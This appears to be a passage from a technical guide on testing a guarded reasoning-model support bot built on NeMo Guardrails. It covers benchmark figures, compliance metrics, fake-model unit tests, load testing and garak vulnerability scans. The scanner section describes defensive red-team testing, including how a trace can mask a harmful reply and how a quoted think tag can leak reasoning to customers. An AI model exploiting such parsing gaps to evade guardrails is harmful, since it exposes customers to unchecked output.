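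Developers can read and test a fuller script, and trace a mistake to a particular line. In a study by Shayanfar and colleagues, three people rated CoDial's decisions 4.27 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 2.46 for an older system that learned its behaviour from data. After looking at some of the code, they were moderately confident that they could fix a bad response.

The main argument for relying on the model's judgement is that customers ask for things nobody planned for. Suppose one writes, "I'm in hospital. Can my sister collect the refund for me?" The shop has no flow for this, so a script would give a stock reply or start the wrong flow. A reasoning model can recognize what the customer needs, ask for the email address and explain the options. If it doesn't ask for the address, `look_up_refund` still returns nothing.

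Judgement is also the only practical choice for rules that are hard to write as code. Ramnauth and colleagues used a second model to check proposed replies in projects on small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, partly because social norms are so hard to turn into exact conditions. They think guardrails can enforce a broad set of rules weakly or a narrow set strongly.

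The shop can have some of each if it divides its rules according to what a mistake would cost:

| Rule | Where to enforce it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Release refund details only after a matching email address | Inside `look_up_refund` | A mistake exposes a stranger's data, and one function controls access |
| Check identity before changing an order | Inside the function that changes orders | The change may be hard to undo |
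| Don't discuss legal action | Guard model with a written policy | The rule depends on meaning, and an occasional mistake is tolerable |
| Ask for the email address early in the conversation | System prompt | A mistake wastes time but reveals nothing |
| Give a legal notice in exact words | Scripted message | The model might paraphrase it |

For this shop, a reasoning model with guarded functions and a few edge checks is a better replacement than a new dialogue program, because only a couple of steps must never go wrong and code can protect each one separately. If a bank must give several warnings in a fixed order and record the customer's consent after each one, a full script may be simpler and safer than a dozen guarded functions, because the bank's rules govern the conversation itself.

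## How can a guarded reasoning model be tested?

A shop has to test the finished bot with the model it plans to use, whether it keeps its refund script or moves the identity check into a function. NVIDIA has published scores for dialogue rails since 2023. These scores are out of date because every model tested answered without a reasoning trace, but they still show what a test of dialogue rails should measure.

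### The tests of 2023

Rebedea and colleagues built two test bots from public collections of labelled messages. Chit-chat covers 76 intents in small talk, and Banking covers 77 intents in questions from a bank's customers. The researchers gave each intent a label and a simple flow, and for chit-chat they also wrote the replies. They tested the bots on at most three messages per intent, for a total of 226 in chit-chat and 231 in Banking. They scored each bot's label and next step, and for chit-chat they also scored the reply.

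NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* still lists these results, with two Google models added in March 2024. These are some of the accuracy figures for Banking:

| Model | Label, exact | Label, near miss allowed | Next step, exact | Next step, near miss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, all examples | 77% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| text-davinci-003, three examples per intent | 65% | Not reported | 73% | Not reported |
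| text-davinci-003, one example per intent | 50% | Not reported | 63% | Not reported |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% | 45% | 73% |
| llama2-13b-chat | 76% | Not reported | 77% | Not reported |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70% | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| text-bison (2024) | 85% | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Small differences here mean little. With 231 messages, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

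The number of examples matters much more. The shop's script has two example sentences for a refund request and one for an email address, but NVIDIA recommends at least three per intent.

In the "near miss" columns, the test replaces an unknown label with the most similar known one if the similarity is above 0.6. This nearly doubled the label score of gpt-3.5-turbo, which often produced its own wording. But with a reasoning model, the same replacement could hide a parsing failure. If the toolkit parses "The message has an email address in it" as a label, the test might replace that sentence with `provide order email` and record an ordinary wrong label. A developer should also run the test with the similarity threshold at zero, which turns the replacement off.

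The model text-davinci-003 chose the right next step more often than the right label, probably because a label such as `request refund` starts no flow. The toolkit then prompts the model for the next step, and the model copies the right one from a similar flow. This is good enough for a test with simple flows. In the shop, the test would mark the bot correct for asking for an email address, even though no flow would be running to check the address. The shop's test should therefore record which flow started as well as what the bot did next.

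### What the current tools measure

The command that produced those scores, `nemoguardrails evaluate topical`, is still in NVIDIA's documentation. A newer command, `nemoguardrails eval`, tests a whole configuration against written policies. In the process described in NVIDIA's *Evaluate Configuration*, the developer writes the policies and a set of customer messages with the expected behaviour, and the tool runs the messages through the bot. A person or a judging model decides whether each reply complies.

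The main result is the compliance rate, the share of interactions that comply with a policy among those it applies to. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* compares this rate to accuracy and refers developers to other tools for precision and recall. The distinction matters when violations are rare, because a bot that should refuse 2 of 100 test messages but answers all 100 still has a compliance rate of 98%. OpenAI's evaluation tool for its own guardrails plots ROC curves, which show a guardrail's false alarm rate at each detection rate.

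NVIDIA's sample judge prompt isn't suited to the refund rule without changes. It includes only the user and assistant messages from the history, so it shows that a customer gave an email address but not whether `check_order_email` returned a match. A custom prompt could include the function's result, because the tool makes the complete event history available to the prompt.

NVIDIA recommends running the judge several times and having people label the interactions where its verdicts differ. This wouldn't catch the missing function result, because the judge could give the same wrong verdict every time. Comparing its verdicts with a small set of human labels, which NVIDIA also recommends, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

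One of NVIDIA's sample prompts also reverses a condition, so it offers the judge the verdict "n/a" only when the tool doesn't allow that verdict. A developer who copies the prompt should swap the two options.

The tool counts model calls and tokens, and it can estimate the delay of a call by adding a fixed time to a set time for each prompt token and each completion token. NVIDIA's sample values for Llama 3.1 8B are 0.25 seconds per call, 0.0001 seconds per prompt token and 0.008 seconds per completion token. A labelling call with 500 prompt tokens and a 5-token label should then take 0.34 seconds, and an 800-token trace would raise that to 6.74 seconds. The estimate leaves out network delay and server load, so it is useful for comparing two configurations but not for predicting the delay customers will experience when traffic is heavy.

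### Why separate scores aren't enough

NVIDIA's evaluation pages don't report a test of dialogue rails with a reasoning model. The closest test is CoDial's, which used a modified toolkit. A more direct test may exist elsewhere, but NVIDIA doesn't cite one.

A model can score well on both following flows and safe reasoning and still fail when used with the toolkit. Suppose a model labels 97% of messages correctly in a test that reads only its final answer, and a judge like ReasoningShield finds nearly all its traces safe. If the shop then runs the model with a 100-token cap, the toolkit may still receive no label. Both scores are still accurate, but neither test passed a real trace through the toolkit's parser under the shop's settings.

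NVIDIA's older tools have the same gap, since they test each type of rail separately. An output rail's score on a list of finished replies doesn't measure how well it handles replies that include reasoning.

### Four versions of the same bot

The shop can test compatibility directly by building four versions of its bot and giving them the same customers. These invented figures show the share of conversations in which the bot obeys the refund rule and also gives the customer what they asked for:

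| | Dialogue rails off | Dialogue rails on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 80% | 95% |
| Reasoning on | 90% | 84% |

Compared with the plain bot, dialogue rails alone add 15 points, reasoning alone adds 10, and the two together add only 4. A developer who tested only the plain bot and the version with both would see the 4-point gain and might be satisfied.

The interaction between the two features is the effect of reasoning with rails, minus its effect without them:

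```text
(84 - 95) - (90 - 80) = -21 points
```

A result near zero would suggest that the features are compatible, and a large negative one would suggest that they clash. With 200 conversations per version, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the shop would need more conversations to rule out a small clash.

The version without rails still needs the refund rule in its system prompt and the shop's functions as tools. NVIDIA also recommends a system prompt as the baseline. Comparing against a baseline shows how much the rails add. In the 2023 paper, Rebedea and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo on 200 prompts, half of them harmful, and found that it declined 93% of the harmful ones without rails and blocked close to 99% with input and output rails.

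Everything else should stay the same across the four versions, and some differences are easy to introduce by accident:

- Reasoning should be a switch on one model. Comparing a small Llama model with a large Nemotron model would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of size. If a model offers only minimal effort, the table should say "minimal", since the model may still reason a little.

- All four versions should run on LLMRails, with `use_iorails=False`, because removing the script could otherwise change the engine too.

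- The input and output checks should use the same guard model and the same settings throughout.

The shop could write simulated customers, each with a goal, an email address and simple instructions for answering questions. Some should give a wrong address or claim that they have already passed the check. A fixed list of customer messages stops making sense when one version of the bot asks for an email address and another asks for an order number. Fixed conversations are still useful for scoring labels, because every version then labels the same message after the same history.

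If the shop plans to use a small model for the labels and a reasoning model for the replies, that is a fifth version. It should have its own row, because "reasoning on, rails on" would otherwise describe two quite different bots.

### What to count

One overall percentage tells the shop that something is wrong but not what to fix. These measures separate the main failures:

| Measure | Definition | Out of |
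|---|---|---|
| Correct intent | The label matches the expected one exactly | Labelling calls |
| Correct next step | The bot takes the expected step within the expected flow | Customer messages |
| Unparseable output | The call returns text, but not a usable label, step or verdict | Rail calls |
| Empty answer | The call returns no text outside the reasoning | All model calls |
| False block | A rail stops an acceptable message or reply | Acceptable messages and replies |
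| Missed violation | A reply that breaks a rule reaches the customer | Replies that break a rule, and all conversations |
| Trace shown to the user | Any reasoning text reaches the customer's screen | Replies |
| Time to first visible word | Time from sending a message to seeing the first word of the answer | Median and slowest 5% |

The first measure and the "expected flow" part of the second apply only to the versions with dialogue rails. A label that isn't in the script, such as `ask about exchange`, may be a legitimate new one, so a person should check such labels before counting them as unparseable.

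Missed violations need to be measured both as a share of rule-breaking replies and as a share of all replies, because the model may break the rule at different rates with and without reasoning. Suppose that, over the same number of conversations, the model without reasoning writes 20 bad replies and the output rail misses 4, while the reasoning model writes 2 and the rail misses 1. With reasoning, the rail's miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, but the number of customers affected falls from 4 to 1.

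Test results should list errors separately. NVIDIA reported that, in its moderation tests, gemini-1.0-pro blocked 63% of harmful prompts and another 36% triggered an error. The model's score could have been 63% or 99%, depending on whether a developer counted the errors as blocked prompts.

Older versions of the toolkit sometimes counted a parsing error in a content-safety check as a pass. According to NVIDIA, version 0.24.0 reports these errors instead. It also lets IORails distinguish a reply that broke a policy from a check that crashed. A low rate of false blocks measured on an earlier version could be partly due to checks that produced no verdict.

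Searching for think tags won't find all the reasoning that reaches the customer's screen. Ronacher, a software developer, wrote in August 2026 that reasoning traces "really are just text" that a model has learned to write before its answer. The model could therefore write some of its reasoning in the visible reply, without tags. If the provider returns the trace, the test can also look for long runs of words that appear in both the trace and the reply. People should also read a sample of the replies.

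For the last measure, the clock should stop at the first word of the actual answer. Otherwise, a fixed message such as "Looking into that for you" would make every version look fast. Load-testing tools may also stop the clock at the first token of the reasoning trace, which the customer never sees.

### How small errors build up

A parsing failure in 1% of calls sounds tolerable. But a message outside the script can need three calls, and a conversation can have ten such messages. If the failures are independent, the share of conversations with at least one is:

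```text
1 - 0.99^(3 × 10) = 0.26
```

About 26% of conversations would contain at least one error. If every message followed the script and needed only the labelling call, just under 10% would.

| Failures per call | Conversations affected, 10 calls | Conversations affected, 30 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |

Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, since some customers write confusing messages and long conversations may produce longer traces. If 1% of calls fail on average and each conversation has 30 calls, the share of conversations with at least one failure could range from 1%, if every call in those conversations fails, to 30%, if no conversation has more than one failure. The shop should count affected conversations directly instead of relying on the formula.

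A retry helps a great deal if the bot can detect the failure and the second attempt is independent of the first. The failure rate per call then falls from 1% to 0.01%, so about 0.3% of 30-call conversations contain a failure. But if the message reliably produces a trace longer than the token cap, the second attempt will fail in the same way.

A clean test run is weaker evidence than it looks. A bot that fails on 1% of calls still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 calls without a failure:

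```text
0.99^300 = 0.049
```

If the shop sees no failures in 300 independent calls, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. A rate close to that limit could still cause failures in a quarter of its long conversations. NVIDIA's moderation and fact-checking tests use 50 samples by default. If none of the 50 fails, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at the same confidence level.

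To keep failures below 1% of 30-call conversations, the shop needs a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000 calls. Showing this with the same confidence takes about 9,000 calls without a failure. At 10 seconds per reasoning trace, the calls would take 25 hours one after another, or about 47 minutes with 32 running at once. The test messages also need to vary, because sending "I want my money back" 9,000 times tests only that sentence.

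### Awkward outputs from a fake model

Rare failures are easier to test when the developer can produce them on demand. Since version 0.22.0, NeMo Guardrails has included `FakeLLMModel`, a stand-in that returns prepared responses in order without calling a real model. NVIDIA's *Testing Your Guardrails Configuration* shows how to give the stand-in a separate reasoning field or make every call raise an error. The `TestChat` helper lets a developer write a test as a short conversation.

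The fake replaces only the model, so the toolkit's own code still handles its output. This sketch adapts NVIDIA's examples to the shop. `OPEN` and `CLOSE` stand for the model's think tags:

```python
import pytest
from nemoguardrails import LLMRails, LLMResponse, RailsConfig
from nemoguardrails.testing import FakeLLMModel
from shop_settings import OPEN, CLOSE

ASK_EMAIL = "Which email address did you use for the order?"
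REPHRASE = "Sorry, could you put that another way?"

CASES = [
    # An opening tag with no closing tag
    (LLMResponse(content=OPEN + "The customer is asking about"),
     REPHRASE),

    # A trace with no answer, because the cap ran out
    (LLMResponse(content="", reasoning="This could be a refund.",
                 finish_reason="length"),
     REPHRASE),

    # A stop string ended the call during the trace
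    (LLMResponse(content="", reasoning="The last turn is ",
                 finish_reason="stop"),
     REPHRASE),

    # A rejected intent name inside the trace
    (LLMResponse(content=OPEN + "\nprovide order email\n"
                 "No, this is about a payment.\n" + CLOSE
                 + "\nask about refund"),
     ASK_EMAIL),
]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("output, expected", CASES)
def test_awkward_label(output, expected):
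    config = RailsConfig.from_path("./shop_test")
    fake = FakeLLMModel(llm_responses=[output])
    app = LLMRails(config, llm=fake)
    reply = app.generate(messages=[{
        "role": "user",
        "content": "Where's my money? I'm sam@example.com"}])
    assert reply["content"] == expected
```

In the first three cases, the bot should ask the customer to rephrase, using a message the shop has to write itself. In the fourth, it should start the refund flow. If the bot sends the right question but puts its reasoning trace in front, the test fails, which shows the shop that a customer could see the trace.

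Each test gives a fake model exactly one response to return. If the toolkit mistakes part of the reasoning trace for a new intent, it calls the model again for a next step. The fake model has no response left and raises an error, so the test fails on a mistake that would go unnoticed in a live conversation.

The second case resembles a bug that NVIDIA has already fixed. NVIDIA says version 0.24.0 correctly handles responses that contain only reasoning, at least when streaming is off. The shop should still keep the test, since a later upgrade could bring the problem back.

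NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.testing.fake_model* lists a `stop` parameter, but NVIDIA doesn't say that the fake model cuts its responses at stop strings. The test for the third case therefore supplies a trace that already ends where the server would have cut it. The shop has to send a request to the real server to find out whether it checks for stop strings inside the trace.

NVIDIA describes the fake as a replacement for the main model, so if the configuration in `./shop_test` assigns `generate_user_intent` to a separate Llama model, the labelling call may still go to Llama. A test configuration without that entry sends the call to the fake.

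Streaming needs separate tests because `TestChat` normally requests complete replies. Even in a streaming test, the fake model splits its text at spaces. An ordinary think tag contains no spaces, so the fake model won't split it in two as a real server can. A team that streams replies would have to write its own fake model to test that case.

These tests run in seconds and cost nothing, so the shop can repeat them after every change to a prompt or version. They check whether the software can handle an awkward output, but measuring how often that output occurs requires calls to the real model.

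### Testing under load

Reasoning also changes how much traffic the shop's servers must handle at once. The average number of conversations waiting for a reply equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each reply takes. If customers send one message a second like the one about swapping a jacket, the figures are:

```text
without reasoning:              1 × 2.4  = 2.4 replies in progress
with reasoning in all calls:    1 × 32.4 = 32.4 replies in progress
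```

A load test that was adequate for the old model would therefore run far too few conversations at once. The longer replies may also exceed time limits elsewhere in the system. For example, a web server that closes connections after 30 seconds would cut off the average reply.

NVIDIA's repository includes load tests built with Locust, an open-source tool that simulates many users. Version 0.24.1 corrected how these tests measure concurrency and added sweeps over several concurrency levels, so older results may not be comparable. The choice of engine also matters, because NVIDIA moved the request queue into IORails in version 0.22.0. That left ordinary requests to LLMRails without a buffer, so a burst of customer requests goes straight to the model's server.

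NVIDIA's *Using AIPerf to Benchmark* shows how to test the model's server alone, with a set prompt length, output length and number of simultaneous requests. The test sets the server to ignore the model's end marker, so every output reaches the chosen length. This makes runs comparable, but real traces vary in length, and one very long trace can delay the requests behind it. The shop could repeat the test with outputs of 200, 800 and 3,000 tokens, then test the complete bot with real messages. It shouldn't judge the quality of the fixed-length outputs, since the model may have finished its answer long before they end.

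Simulated users can also hide a slowdown. If each one waits for a reply before writing again, a slower bot receives fewer messages. Real customers keep arriving, so the shop should also test with a fixed number of new messages per second.

NVIDIA reported that throughput fell by about 13%, from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second for each interaction, as the company added more safeguards. The test covered content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection, but not scripted dialogue.

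### Scanners that score the trace

A vulnerability scanner sends a model many hostile prompts and scores what comes back. If it treats the reasoning trace as part of the answer, the score can be wrong in either direction:

| What the model returns | What the customer would see | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A trace that repeats a harmful request, then a refusal | A safe reply | The scanner reports a failure |
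| A trace that considers refusing, then a harmful answer | A harmful reply | The scanner finds words of refusal and reports a pass |
| The first part of a long trace, cut off by the cap | Nothing, if the bot removes the trace | The scanner scores text that isn't an answer |

The open-source scanner garak can remove reasoning traces, but only if the developer sets both `skip_seq_start` and `skip_seq_end`, which mark the beginning and end of the text to remove. According to garak's documentation, both are empty by default. The default token cap is 150, so the output would stop partway through an 800-token trace, before the answer.

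NVIDIA's *Auditing a Local NIM in Docker* gives a better configuration for a reasoning model. It sets Auditor, which runs garak, to use the think tags as markers and a cap of 3,200 tokens. But a sample log on the same page shows a request to a version of DeepSeek-R1 with the stop strings "#" and ";". A semicolon in the trace could end the output before the closing tag.

The garak documentation doesn't cover what happens when the closing tag is missing. A missing tag is also a problem for NVIDIA's separate evaluation software, at least in the 2025 version of *Source code for nemo_eval.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor*, which deletes everything up to the closing tag. If there is no closing tag, it deletes nothing, and the unfinished trace is scored as the answer.

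The same code can also make a bot look better than it is. If a closing tag quoted from a customer's message makes the live bot's parser end the trace too early, the rest of the reasoning leaks into the bot's answer. NVIDIA's evaluation code still removes everything up to the real closing tag, so the test would score a clean answer.

The shop should therefore scan the complete bot at the address its website uses. According to its documentation, garak accepts chatbots as well as bare models. The two markers should stay empty for this scan so that garak treats any reasoning the customer could see as part of the reply. A second scan of the model alone can use the markers, with no stop strings and a cap large enough for both the trace and the answer.
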